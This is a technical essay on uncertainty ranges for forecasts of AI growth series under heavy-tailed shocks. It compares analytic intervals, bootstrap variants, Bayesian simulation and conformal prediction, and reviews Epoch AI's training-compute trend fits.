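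These distributions matter because of the generalised central limit theorem, which *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) reproduces in full. The sum of independent shocks approaches a stable distribution with the same tail index as the shocks if that index is below 2, and a normal distribution if it is above 2. A forecaster can therefore work out how long-range errors behave from how heavy the tails are, without knowing the shocks' exact distribution.

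When the tail index α is below 2, the typical sizes of the sum of n shocks and of the largest single shock both grow as n^(1/α), so one shock can remain a large part of the total however many years pass. With a tail index of 3, the largest shock grows only as n^(1/3) while the sum grows as √n, so any single year gradually matters less.

Volatility has no true value in this case, but a forecaster can still compute a standard deviation from the data. The physics paper *Anomalous jumping in a double-well potential* shows in an appendix that the variance estimated from n shocks grows as n^(2/α−1) and itself follows a heavy-tailed distribution, with index α/2. At α = 1.5, a history eight times as long typically gives twice the variance. Two forecasters with equally long histories can also get very different estimates if only one history includes a big jump.

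### An error formula without a variance

A stable distribution has a scale γ, which measures its width as the standard deviation does for a normal distribution. At α = 2, the standard deviation is √2 × γ. Two rules for scales replace the usual rules for variances. Multiplying a shock by a constant a multiplies its scale by |a|. When independent shocks with the same α are added, the scale of the total, raised to the power α, equals the sum of their individual scales, each raised to the power α. Both rules come from the statistician John Nolan, and an appendix of *Efficient Ensemble Conditional Independence Test Framework for Causal Discovery* (2025) sets them out.

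As before, the forecast error is the mistake in the drift carried forward τ years plus the τ future shocks. The future shocks each have scale γ, so together they contribute τγ^α. The mistake in the drift is the average of the m past shocks, with the sign reversed. Over τ years each past shock enters the error with weight τ/m, which gives it a scale of (τ/m)γ. Raising this to the power α and adding up m of them gives m × (τ/m)^α × γ^α, or τ^α m^(1−α) γ^α. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

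scale of error = γ × (τ + τ^α m^(1−α))^(1/α)

At α = 2 the bracket becomes τ + τ²/m, which is A, and the multiplier is √A. For every α, the two terms are equal when τ = m, so the uncertain drift still dominates once the horizon is longer than the history. The table gives the multiplier for a history of ten log-increments.

| Years ahead | α = 2 (normal) | α = 1.8 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
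| 1 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 3.15 | 4.18 | 6.44 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 5.28 | 7.37 | 12.1 |

The multiplier understates how much heavier tails widen a forecast range, because they also push the ends of a 90% range further out in units of scale. A scale of 0.354 corresponds to a volatility of 0.5 when α is 2. At that scale, the middle half of yearly shocks covers almost the same range at α = 1.5 as at α = 2, so ordinary years look alike under the two distributions. But for a five-year forecast from ten log-increments, with the scale known, the 90% range is a factor of 9.5 either way at α = 2, about 16 at α = 1.8 and about 90 at α = 1.5. For a quantity that has grown fivefold a year, a factor of 90 either way means average growth of between 2 and 12 times a year. A θ of 0.63 widened the range only to a factor of 26.

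Carry-over between years has a somewhat smaller effect when the variance is infinite. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) finds that extreme totals then come from a big jump and the increments that follow it. If a fraction θ of each shock recurs the next year, Nolan's rules imply that carry-over multiplies long-range errors by (1+θ)/(1+θ^α)^(1/α). With θ = 0.63, that factor is 1.38 for normal shocks (α = 2) and 1.24 for α = 1.5.

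The dividing line at a tail index of 2 is much less sharp over a few decades than in the limit. Taleb measures how fast the average size of a sum grows as more shocks are added. Over the first 30 shocks, a Student distribution with a tail index of 2.25 spreads about as fast as a stable distribution with α = 1.68, even though the Student distribution has finite variance. Finite variance therefore does not guarantee that √A is the right multiplier for the next ten years.

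### Why longer histories help less

With normal shocks, the error in the estimated drift shrinks as 1/√m, so a history four times as long halves it. With stable shocks, the scale of the error shrinks as m^(1/α−1). At α = 1.5 this is m^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much history. At α = 1.2 it takes 64 times as much. At α = 1 a longer history does not help, since the average of any number of shocks is as variable as a single shock.

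Replacing the average with a better estimator cannot, in general, overcome this. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, review a theorem for distributions whose moments exist only up to order 1+a, for a between 0 and 1. For any method of estimating the mean, the error shrinks no faster than n^(−a/(1+a)) on at least one such distribution. With a tail index of 1.5, a can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so the rate again approaches n^(−1/3).

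Lugosi and Mendelson recommend the median of means, in which the forecaster splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. This makes a very large miss much less likely, because one extreme value can distort only one group's average. However, their guarantee requires at least 24 groups for 90% confidence, which is more than the number of observations in a yearly AI series.

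Their argument that no estimator does better in the worst case uses two distributions that both give zero in nearly every draw. One occasionally gives a large positive value, and the other an equally large negative one. Their means differ, but most short samples from either contain only zeros, so the two usually can't be told apart.

Rare jumps also make growth rates estimated from short histories unreliable. Suppose a quantity jumps by 2 natural-log units once every 20 years on average, which adds 0.1 per year to its drift. About 60% of ten-year histories contain no jump, and the drift estimated from them is 0.1 too low. If the history contains one jump, the estimate is 0.1 too high. Over a ten-year forecast, either error changes the result by a factor of 2.7.

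A single jump barely moves the median log-increment, so the median is a good alternative to the average when shocks are symmetric. If jumps are mostly upward, as one would expect from breakthroughs or sudden increases in spending, the median underestimates long-run growth because it leaves out the jumps.

### Medians and expected levels

The errors so far have been on the logarithmic scale. Converting a forecast back into FLOP or hours makes the average much more sensitive to the tails. If the logarithm of the future level is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the median is the central forecast and the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median. In the earlier five-year example s was 1.37, so the median is 3,125-fold growth and the mean is about 8,000-fold.

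If the logarithm of the level has a power-law upper tail, the mean level is infinite, whether the tail index is 1.5, 3 or 30. With an index of 3, an outcome 21 natural-log units above the median is 2.7 times higher than one 20 units above it, but the chance of exceeding it is only 14% lower. Each further unit multiplies the level by 2.7 again but lowers the probability by a smaller percentage, so the sum of level times probability grows without limit.

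Cassidy and colleagues met this problem when they priced stock options under the assumption that the logarithm of the share price follows a Student distribution. The integral for the average price diverged, so they capped the price or cut off the distribution at an upper limit, and suggested that the parties to the contract could agree on the limit. With 5 degrees of freedom and a volatility of 0.4, the price would exceed a limit set at a 10.6-fold rise once in 1,000 cases, and one set at a 48-fold rise once in 10,000 cases. They considered even the 1-in-1,000 probability unrealistic.

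The problem also arises with normal shocks when the forecaster accounts for uncertainty about the volatility. The forecast range then comes from a Student distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom, which, taken literally, gives an infinite mean level at every horizon.

Medians and other quantiles do not have this problem. Taking exponentials keeps outcomes in the same order, so the median level is the exponential of the median logarithm, and the ends of a 90% range convert in the same way. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost for this reason, and note that, unlike the mean, it does not require estimating the variance. A forecast for a heavy-tailed quantity should therefore report a median and quantiles. Anyone who needs an expected value, for example to budget for computing power, has to choose and state an upper limit, because the answer may depend mainly on that limit.

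The usual central forecast extends the average log-increment. When shocks include rare upward jumps, that average is above the median, so growth in most years is slower than average. For horizons shorter than the history, the forecast is therefore somewhat too high to be the median outcome.

### What the technology hindcasts could detect

Farmer and Lafond tested heavy tails as one possible explanation for the unexpectedly large errors in their hindcasts. In an appendix, they simulated random walks with drift, drawing the shocks from Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom. They compared the growth of the errors with that under normal shocks and under a model in which part of each shock recurs a year later. The Student shocks enlarged the errors mostly at short horizons and had little effect at long ones. Recurring shocks raised the errors at medium and long horizons by a roughly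 constant proportion, which was closer to the pattern in the data. Farmer and Lafond concluded that heavy tails were not the main cause of the excess error.

The conclusion is reasonable for the two distributions tested, which have tail indices of 3 and 7, but the simulations do not cover distributions with infinite variance.

Their test is also poorly suited to finding jumps, because it divides each error by the volatility estimated from the same window of past data. Suppose the window holds m log-increments that are all equal except for one jump of size J. The jump shifts the estimated drift by J/m and makes the estimated volatility J/√m. After τ years the drift error grows to τJ/m, which is τ/√m times the estimated volatility. This ratio doesn't depend on J, and it is exactly one standard deviation of the drift error in the formula for A. So even a huge jump inside the window produces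 an ordinary-looking rescaled error, and only a jump after the forecast date stands out. This probably partly explains why heavy tails showed up mainly at short horizons, where future shocks make up most of the error.

Farmer and Lafond's filter for statistically significant improvement works in the same direction. If a technology's cost fell in one year and stayed flat in all the others, its average decline would be exactly one standard error from zero. The filter requires about 1.3, so it would exclude this technology. The 53 series may therefore include too few technologies that improve in rare jumps.

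### Too few years to measure the tail

A tail index of 1.5 implies very different ranges from a normal distribution, so a forecaster would like to estimate the index from the data. But 10 to 20 observations are too few, because the estimate depends on the largest few shocks. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) fits a power law by maximum likelihood, which gives the tail index a standard error of roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of observations in the tail. If the five largest of 20 yearly shocks count as the tail, an estimate of 2 has a standard error of 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from no finite mean to a comfortably finite variance.

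Even this assumes that the data follow a power law and that the forecaster knows where the tail begins. When the starting point is known, Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 observations for a reliable index. To locate the starting point as well, they needed about 1,000 observations in the tail, though they had made that test deliberately hard. When they drew samples of 100 or fewer observations from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, their test could not rule out a power law for any of the three. They point out that distributions that are indistinguishable within the data can give enormously different answers for the rare, large events a forecaster is trying to allow for.

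Estimates of the tail index can also be wrong in large samples. Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a stable distribution with index 1.8 and applied two common methods, a straight-line fit to the tail on logarithmic axes and the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations. Both gave a tail index of about 2.8 to 2.9, which would normally lead a researcher to conclude that the variance is finite. The straight-line fit gave 1.83 when it used only the top 0.5% or fewer of a million draws. The bias was severe for indices close to 2 and small at 1.5 and below. In a similar experiment, *On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011) combined maximum likelihood with goodness-of-fit tests, as Clauset and colleagues do, and estimated an index of 2.14 from 2,502 draws with a true index of 1.7.

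Stock markets have enough data to measure how heavy a tail is. Cassidy and colleagues fitted a Student distribution to about 20,000 daily returns of the Dow Jones index and found 2.65 degrees of freedom, with an uncertainty of 0.11. They note that a Student distribution can also arise when each day's return is normal but the volatility varies over time. So even a well-measured heavy tail is not enough to tell whether the large moves come from rare jumps or from periods of high volatility.

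Total economic output is a closer comparison for AI growth, since it is also a large aggregate that grows roughly exponentially. *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?* (Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini, 2006) fits a family of distributions with a shape parameter that equals 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails. For 235 quarters of US GDP growth, the parameter was 1.18, with a standard error of 0.15. It was also near 1 for monthly industrial production in most of the other 12 developed countries studied, with Canada the clearest exception. Removing outliers and the correlation between neighbouring quarters hardly changed the US result.

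A Laplace distribution has finite variance, and its tails fall exponentially. They are thinner than a power law's but still matter for a forecast. The chance of a shock four standard deviations above the average is 1.7 in 1,000, more than half the chance under the Student distribution. At six standard deviations, the Laplace chance is about one-ninth of the Student chance. Fagiolo and colleagues also found that the tails of GDP growth became thinner when they measured growth over several quarters instead of one, as the central limit theorem predicts for shocks with finite variance.

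However, their family of distributions cannot produce power-law tails. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a consensus that GDP growth is close to a Laplace distribution in the centre and has power-law tails. It also discusses a study that fitted a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1 and no mean, to growth in almost every country. It criticises the study for having at most 61 observations per country, which is too few to fit a power law in the tail. An AI series with 16 yearly observations has about a quarter as many.

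Quarterly or monthly AI data would increase the number of observations but would not lengthen the period in which a rare jump could have occurred. For US industrial production, for example, Fagiolo and colleagues estimated a shape parameter of 0.99 from monthly data since 1947. When they started in 1921, which added the Great Depression, the estimate fell to 0.62, indicating much fatter tails.

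## Ways of producing an uncertainty range

A forecaster with 10 or 20 yearly values cannot measure how heavy the tail is, but still has to put a range around the forecast. The usual methods give very different ranges when the history contains one unusual year. To compare them, take an invented quantity with these ten yearly log-increments:

1.2, 1.5, 1.3, 1.6, 1.4, 4.0, 1.1, 1.5, 0.2, 1.4

In most years it grew three- to fivefold, but it grew 55-fold in the sixth year and only 1.2-fold in the ninth. The average annual increase in its natural log is 1.52, so the median forecast is about 2,000-fold growth over the next five years. Without the sixth year, the average is 1.24 and the forecast is about 500-fold.

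R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of forecast error: random shocks, errors in the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and the chance that the process behind the data will change. Ranges for time series forecasts generally account only for the random shocks.

### Analytic intervals

An analytic interval comes from a formula, such as the random-walk one, that needs only the drift, the volatility, the length of the history and the horizon. With all ten increments, the volatility is 0.96 and the 90% range is a factor of about 120 either way, or growth of 16 to 245,000 times in five years. Without the sixth year, the volatility is 0.42 and the factor is about 9, so the range is 57 to 4,500 times.

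One year of very fast growth lowers the bottom of the range from 57 to 16 times. The formula uses the same volatility for upward and downward shocks, so an upward jump also makes large downward shocks seem more likely.

The formula also assumes that shocks are normally distributed. Lam and Veall's *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* shows that the standard formula for regression forecasts can fail badly when they are not, and that the failure gets worse as the sample grows. More data improve the estimate of the line, but the formula still assumes the wrong distribution for the next shock.

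### Redrawing the data

The simplest bootstrap resamples the data points and fits a trend line to each resample. In the example, the data points are the eleven yearly levels connected by the ten log-increments. The trend line fitted to the original levels rises about 3,700-fold in five years, and the resamples give an uncertainty range of about a factor of 2 either way.

This range is narrow partly because it is a confidence interval for the slope and includes no future shocks. The method also treats the jump as part of the trend. All five levels from the sixth year onwards include the jump, so a redraw misses it only if all eleven points come from the same side of it, which happens about once in 700 redraws. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, argues that redrawing the observations of a time series makes no sense, because they are ordered and depend on one another. Redrawing is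 easier to defend when the points are separate AI models, as in Epoch AI's bootstrap of compute growth, although models released after a jump may still share it.

Statisticians therefore usually redraw the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted model. They add redrawn residuals to the fitted line, refit the line, and add one more residual to its forecast. The resulting prediction interval relies heavily on the fitted model. For a trend line through the invented series, the interval extends less than a factor of 10 either way. The line does not describe the series well, since the five residuals before the jump are all negative and the next three are all positive. Redrawing them in random order hides this pattern. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which bootstrapped ranges were "far too narrow".

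In a random walk with drift, the residuals are the log-increments minus their average, so redrawing residuals amounts to redrawing increments. The forecaster draws ten increments with replacement and averages them to get a drift, then draws five more and subtracts the original average from each to get the future shocks. The 4.0 increment is missing from 35% of the samples of ten, appears once in 39%, and appears at least twice in 26%. Median growth over five years is about 500-fold in samples without it, about 2,000-fold in samples with one copy, and about 7,900-fold in samples with two.

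With future shocks included, the median is about 1,600 times and the 90% range runs from about 55 to 170,000 times. The lower end is much higher than the analytic interval's, because the jump now widens only the upper side. However, a bootstrap of increments cannot produce a yearly shock larger than the largest in the data. It also takes the frequency of jumps from the data, so each future year has a one-in-ten chance of another 4.0 increment.

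Redrawing single years destroys any link between neighbouring years, so a block bootstrap redraws runs of consecutive years instead. Ten years contain six overlapping blocks of five years, and five of those blocks include the sixth year, when the jump of 4.0 occurred. In a new ten-year history made from two randomly drawn blocks, the jump appears twice in 25 cases out of 36 and is missing in only one. The average drift across redraws therefore rises from 1.52 to 1.74, which triples the five-year forecast to about 6,000 times. This increase occurs only because the jump happened near the middle of the series. Letting blocks wrap around from the last year to the first gives every year equal weight, but ten years still contain only two non-overlapping blocks of five.

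A hierarchical bootstrap suits data that come in groups. The forecaster redraws the groups, then the items within each chosen group, which allows for errors shared by items in the same group. METR uses this kind of bootstrap for time horizons. Suppose that each level in the invented series is an average over many measurements and has a standard error of 0.1. Redrawing the measurements changes the 4.0 to perhaps 3.9 or 4.1, but every redraw still contains the jump. The 90% range for five-year growth is only about 12% either way because it covers only measurement error.

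### Why the bootstrap fails under infinite variance

The bootstrap assumes that redrawn samples vary around the observed sample as real samples vary around the truth. This holds for an average when the variance is finite and the history is long, because each value then has little influence. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that it does not hold for averages of infinite-variance shocks that follow a generalised central limit theorem. The bootstrap distribution does not settle to a fixed shape, however long the history.

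The largest shocks cause the bootstrap's failure. Another history of the same length would have a different largest shock, perhaps 2 or perhaps 9, but the bootstrap can only redraw shocks that the forecaster has already seen. In a long history, the number of copies of the largest shock in a redraw follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, so a redraw omits it 37% of the time. These omissions stop mattering as the history grows if the variance is finite, because the largest shock becomes a negligible part of the total, but they continue to matter if the variance is infinite.

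*Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Hall, 1990) shows that a few extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution when data are heavy-tailed. Two forecasters with equally long histories from the same process can therefore get bootstrap ranges of quite different widths and shapes. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a weak form of the bootstrap needs finite variance to work reliably, so a better way of redrawing the same number of values would not help.

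The usual remedy is to draw fewer values. In an m-out-of-n bootstrap, the forecaster draws m values with replacement from a history of n, where m is large but a small fraction of n. Subsampling does the same without replacement. Most redraws then omit the largest value in the history, and other large values become the extremes, much as they would in a new sample. An average of m values varies more than an average of n, so the forecaster multiplies the spread by (m/n)^(1−1/α), where α is the tail index.

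With ten years of data and m = 5, 59% of redraws leave out the 4.0. The correction factor is 0.71 if the tail index α is 2 and 0.89 if it is 1.2, so the forecaster needs to know α, which cannot be estimated from so few years. *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case* (Romano and Wolf, 1999) removes that need by subsampling the t-statistic, which is the average's error divided by its estimated standard error. As the sample grows, the distribution of this statistic approaches a fixed shape whether or not the variance is finite.

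In simulated samples of 100 values, the normal formula's 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean 68% of the time for Pareto data with a tail index of 1.5. Pareto data have a power-law tail on the upper side only. The best subsampling method reached 88%. For symmetric stable data with the same index, the normal formula reached 92%. One-sided jumps therefore make the intervals miss the true mean more often than heavy tails alone do, and jumps in AI growth are probably mostly upward.

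Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, found that at a tail index of 1.5, neither m-out-of-n resampling nor subsampling worked well for any resample size m unless the sample had around 2,000 values. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, note that subsampling also gives much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap. Cornea and Davidson instead estimate the tail index and skewness and simulate new samples from the matching stable distribution. Their method performed well with 100 values, except when the index was close to 1 and the distribution was very skewed. It is hard to use with a yearly AI series because it relies on an estimate of the tail index.

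### Medians and trimmed means

A forecaster can also replace the average with something less sensitive to extremes. The median of the ten increments is 1.4, which gives growth of about 1,100 times in five years. The median would still be 1.4 if the sixth year were left out or if its increment had been 8.0. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values before averaging. Dropping the 4.0 and the 0.2 gives a mean of 1.375, or growth of about 970 times in five years. Bootstrapping the median does not require a finite variance.

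Both estimates lose some information. When shocks are normal, the median of a long history has about 57% more variance than the average. Recurring jumps are a bigger problem. If one year in ten does have growth of 4.0, the long-run drift is 1.52, and using the median makes the five-year level too low by a factor of 1.8. Neither estimate makes the next five years less uncertain, so a forecaster who leaves the jump out of the drift still needs to include jumps in the future shocks.

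### Simulation from models and judgments

In a Bayesian simulation, the forecaster chooses a model and a prior distribution for its parameters, then updates the prior to a posterior using the data. Each simulated future draws one set of parameters from the posterior, then draws future shocks using those parameters. The range therefore covers both future shocks and errors in the parameter estimates. With normal shocks and the standard uninformative prior, the range for the invented series exactly matches the analytic interval, a factor of about 120 either way.

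The assumed distribution of shocks has a large effect on the result. If shocks follow a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the jump of 4.0 is an unlikely but possible draw and gets only about one-thirtieth of the weight of an ordinary year. The best-fitting drift is then 1.37, or growth of about 930 times in five years. Unlike a bootstrap, this method can also simulate jumps larger than 4.0. The top of the range then depends heavily on the prior for the tail index, since a single extreme year provides little information about it.

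Monte Carlo simulation with judged priors takes some of its distributions from the forecaster's judgment. Suppose the forecaster treats the sixth year as a separate kind of event, which adds 2.76 to a year's log-increment, and uses the other nine years for ordinary growth. If the forecaster thinks such events happen once in 200 years, the upper end of the 90% range is growth of about 6,000 times in five years. The upper end rises to about 12,000 times with an assumed rate of once in 50 years, and to about 130,000 times with once in ten years. The data cannot determine which rate is right, because one jump in ten years is compatible with a yearly chance anywhere between 0.5% and 39%.

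Running thousands of simulations from a judgment makes the output smoother but adds no evidence. Chatfield reports that judged ranges are generally too narrow because people are overconfident in their forecasts. Judgments about AI can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that between two large expert surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

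A mixture of models draws some simulated futures from each of several models. Giving equal weight to the analytic forecasts with and without the sixth year produces a median of about 770 times and a 90% range of about 33 to 77,000 times. The weights again depend partly on judgment, and the mixture cannot cover a possibility that all its models leave out.

Chatfield describes a statistician's assessment of ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models gave very different forecasts, and none of their ranges included the actual price. Only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future within a given model, the only part analysts normally count.

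### Ranges from past forecast errors

A forecaster can also base the range on the size of past errors instead of on theory. In-sample residuals are a model's errors on the data used to fit it. Out-of-sample errors are its errors in forecasting data not used to fit it, and they are usually larger. In the invented series, the trend line fitted to all eleven levels passes 1.5 below the level reached in the sixth year, while a line fitted only to the earlier levels misses it by 2.6. The first line has a smaller error because the jump pulled it upwards.

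Ranges built from in-sample residuals, a model's errors on the data used to fit it, tend to be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond note this in explaining why they used hindcasts. In an example from Chatfield, neural networks fitted to airline passenger data had one-step errors with a standard deviation about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. More complicated networks fitted the old data better but forecast the new data worse. In a test cited by R-bloggers, 95% ranges from exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that gives recent data more weight, contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

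Wider multipliers can make up for this. Gardner, at the University of Houston, used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any finite-variance distribution can lie far from its mean. This gives a 95% range of 4.5 standard deviations either way, which would contain nearly every outcome if shocks were normal and their size known. On 111 series from the M-competition, a large forecasting contest, these ranges contained 95.8% of later values, which suggests that the fitted errors were far too small. In the invented series, a 90% Chebyshev range extends a factor of about 4,000 either way. Chatfield warns that such ranges can become too wide to be useful.

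The more direct solution is to measure out-of-sample errors with hindcasts. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) does this with a moving window of w observations, so a history of n observations gives n − τ − w + 1 errors for forecasts τ periods ahead. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors to the latest forecast gives a 90% range.

A range built from past errors also corrects for some kinds of model error. If the model's forecasts are consistently too low, the past errors are mostly positive and move the range up. Lee and Scholtes tested 80% ranges on simulated series of 120 observations. When they biased the forecasts by one standard deviation of the shocks, the model's own one-step ranges contained 59% of outcomes, and the ranges from past errors contained 78% to 79%. When the data followed a random walk but the model assumed that shocks fade,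 the model's ten-step ranges contained 67% of outcomes, and those from past errors contained 71% to 73%.

The method assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, so a forecaster should use growth rates instead of levels. The window must also keep a fixed length. Forecasts tend to become more accurate as the history grows, so early errors would not represent later ones. Lee and Scholtes found the ranges fairly reliable up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations.

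Ten years of data are far too few to estimate an uncertainty range from hindcast errors. With a five-year window and a five-year horizon, the invented series allows only one hindcast. The forecast total log-increment is 7.0 and the actual total is 8.2, an underestimate by a factor of 3.3. At a one-year horizon, the five errors are +2.6, −0.86, −0.38, −1.72 and −0.24. The increment of 4.0 causes the large positive error, then makes the next four forecasts too high because it stays in the window. Since all five errors reflect the same event, they contain much less information than five independent errors would.

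AI forecasters cannot pool errors from many series the way Farmer and Lafond did. Model-based ranges work better when conditions change. Australia's central bank notes that these ranges can account for new information and longer horizons, but can also be unrealistic (RBA 2012).

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range with a guaranteed probability of containing the next value. In the split version, the forecaster fits a model to part of the data and computes its absolute errors on n other observations. The half-width of a 90% range is the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9 × (n+1), rounded up. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that the guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the observations are equally likely to occur in any order. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank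 among the n+1 errors, so the range covers the next value at least 90% of the time, whatever the model and even if the variance is infinite.

To keep the guarantee, a finite 90% range needs at least nine errors, and a finite 95% range needs at least 19. With only five errors, a 90% range would use the sixth-smallest, which doesn't exist, so the range is infinite. In the example, the first five years give an average log growth of 1.4, and the errors over the next five are 2.6, 0.3, 0.1, 1.2 and 0. An 80% range uses the largest error, so it puts next year's growth between 0.3 and 55 times. For a five-year forecast there is only one error, which supports a 50% range at most.

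A jackknife uses the data more fully by leaving out one year at a time, forecasting it from the other nine and recording the error. The usual 90% rule takes the ninth smallest of the ten errors, which is 1.47 and comes from the year with an increment of 0.2. This discards the jump and gives a range of 1.05 to 20 times for next year's growth. The split conformal rule takes the largest error instead, which widens the range to 0.3 to 72 times.

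Time series are not exchangeable, but some departures from exchangeability matter less than others. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) showed that the jackknife can lose much of its coverage even when each value is linked only to its neighbours. In their simulations of 200 observations, leaving out a window of several consecutive observations fixed this. The loss of coverage was worst when they forecast many quantities at once and mild when they forecast only a few.

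*Predictive inference for time series* (2025) describes a result that limits split conformal prediction's loss of coverage to the order of √(t/n), where t is roughly how many periods past values continue to affect the series and n is the number of forecast errors used for calibration. The limit is small when there are hundreds of errors and t is small, but with only five errors it guarantees almost nothing.

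Structural breaks are more damaging. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) simulated 300 observations for fitting, 300 for measuring errors and 300 for testing. When the average of the series shifted by one standard deviation at the start of the test, 90% split conformal ranges covered about 84% of the test observations.

Several adjusted methods kept coverage close to 90%. One gives recent errors more weight. Another, adaptive conformal inference, widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success:

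α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) the rate used for forecast t, γ the step size, and miss(t) equals 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, one miss moves the next range only from 90% to 90.9%. Stocker and colleagues' simulations allowed 300 such corrections, but a yearly forecast gets one a year, and a five-year forecast gets its first after five years. Giving recent errors more weight also reduces the effective number of errors, which is a problem in short series. If each year counts for 80% as much as the next, ten errors are no longer enough for a finite 90% range under Barber and colleagues' method.

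The table shows what each method can cover when its assumptions hold and the history is long enough.

| Method | Shocks | Dependence between years | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic interval | Normal | Only what the formula includes | None |
| Bootstrap of data points | No future shocks | None | None |
| Bootstrap of residuals or increments | Sizes already seen | None | None |
| Block bootstrap | Sizes already seen | Within a block | None |
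| Hierarchical bootstrap | No future shocks, only measurement error | Shared errors within groups | None |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap and subsampling | Effect of heavy tails on the drift only | None, unless drawn in blocks | None |
| Bayesian simulation | Any the model specifies | Any the model specifies | Parameter errors only |
| Monte Carlo with judged priors | Any the forecaster imagines | Any the forecaster imagines | Only alternatives the forecaster adds |
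| Mixture of models | Those in its models | Those in its models | Differences between its models |
| Past forecast errors | Sizes already seen | Stable patterns | Errors that persist |
| Conformal prediction | Any, including heavy tails | Short-lived | Errors that persist |

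## Training compute: fitting the trend and allowing for breaks

Training compute is the longest of the four AI data series, and nearly everyone who extrapolates it uses Epoch AI's data. Forecasters have produced ranges for future training compute by resampling the data points, judging when fast growth will end, and adding normally distributed noise to the growth rate. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

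### The 2024 fit

By May 2024, Epoch AI had about three times as many compute estimates as it had for its early 2022 analysis. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date for notable models, meaning those with more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art benchmark result, historical importance or wide use. The estimated growth rate was 4.1x a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x) and 4.4x a year for models released since February 2022 (1.5x to 11.8x). The intervals come from a bootstrap of 1,000 samples.

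The standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter of the points around the line, divided by the spread of their dates and by the square root of their number. Notable models scatter widely. When Epoch AI tested the line on models left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 3.27, apparently in powers of ten, so a typical model lay a factor of about 60 above or below the line. That scatter mostly averages out over 14 years but not over 27 months, when a few large models near the start or end of the period can tilt the whole line.

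If this scatter is normally distributed, a 90% prediction interval for the next notable model would extend a factor of about 900 above and below the trend, however well we know the growth rate. But most forecasts concern the largest models, which are less scattered. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest at release, training compute has grown by a factor of 5.3 a year since 2010 (4.9 to 5.7). That rate changed little when the cutoff varied from the single largest model to the 20 largest.

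Training compute for language models grew faster, by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (7.4 to 12.2). Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the frontier. Once the largest language models reached the frontier around mid-2020, growth among the top ten slowed to a factor of about 5 a year (3.1 to 7.3). Individual companies had similar growth rates with wide intervals, such as a factor of 5 a year for OpenAI (3 to 10) and 7 for Meta (5 to 10).

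Later data have not changed the central estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is about half as wide as the 2024 interval for the top ten language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the training compute of the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

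### Rival curves

A straight line assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI compared it with two straight lines that meet at a break date, two lines with a jump in level between them, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. It scored each fit by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better. For the broken lines, it chose the break date with the best score that left at least ten models on each side.

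For notable models, the single line had the best score at 1,352, compared with 1,355 for the hyperbolic curve, 1,358 for the two lines that meet and 1,361 for the version with a jump. But the two lines that meet beat the single line in 42% of the bootstrap samples, and the version with a jump did so in 46%. Resampling therefore often produces an apparent break that the actual data do not clearly support.

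The estimated growth rates after these breaks can be implausibly high. When the trend was fitted as two lines that meet, the interval for recent growth ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year. When the fit allowed a jump between the lines, the upper end reached 160 million. In some samples the best break falls in late 2023, which leaves only months of data to determine the last slope. A forecaster who estimates both the date of the last break and the growth since then from the data can end up extrapolating noise.

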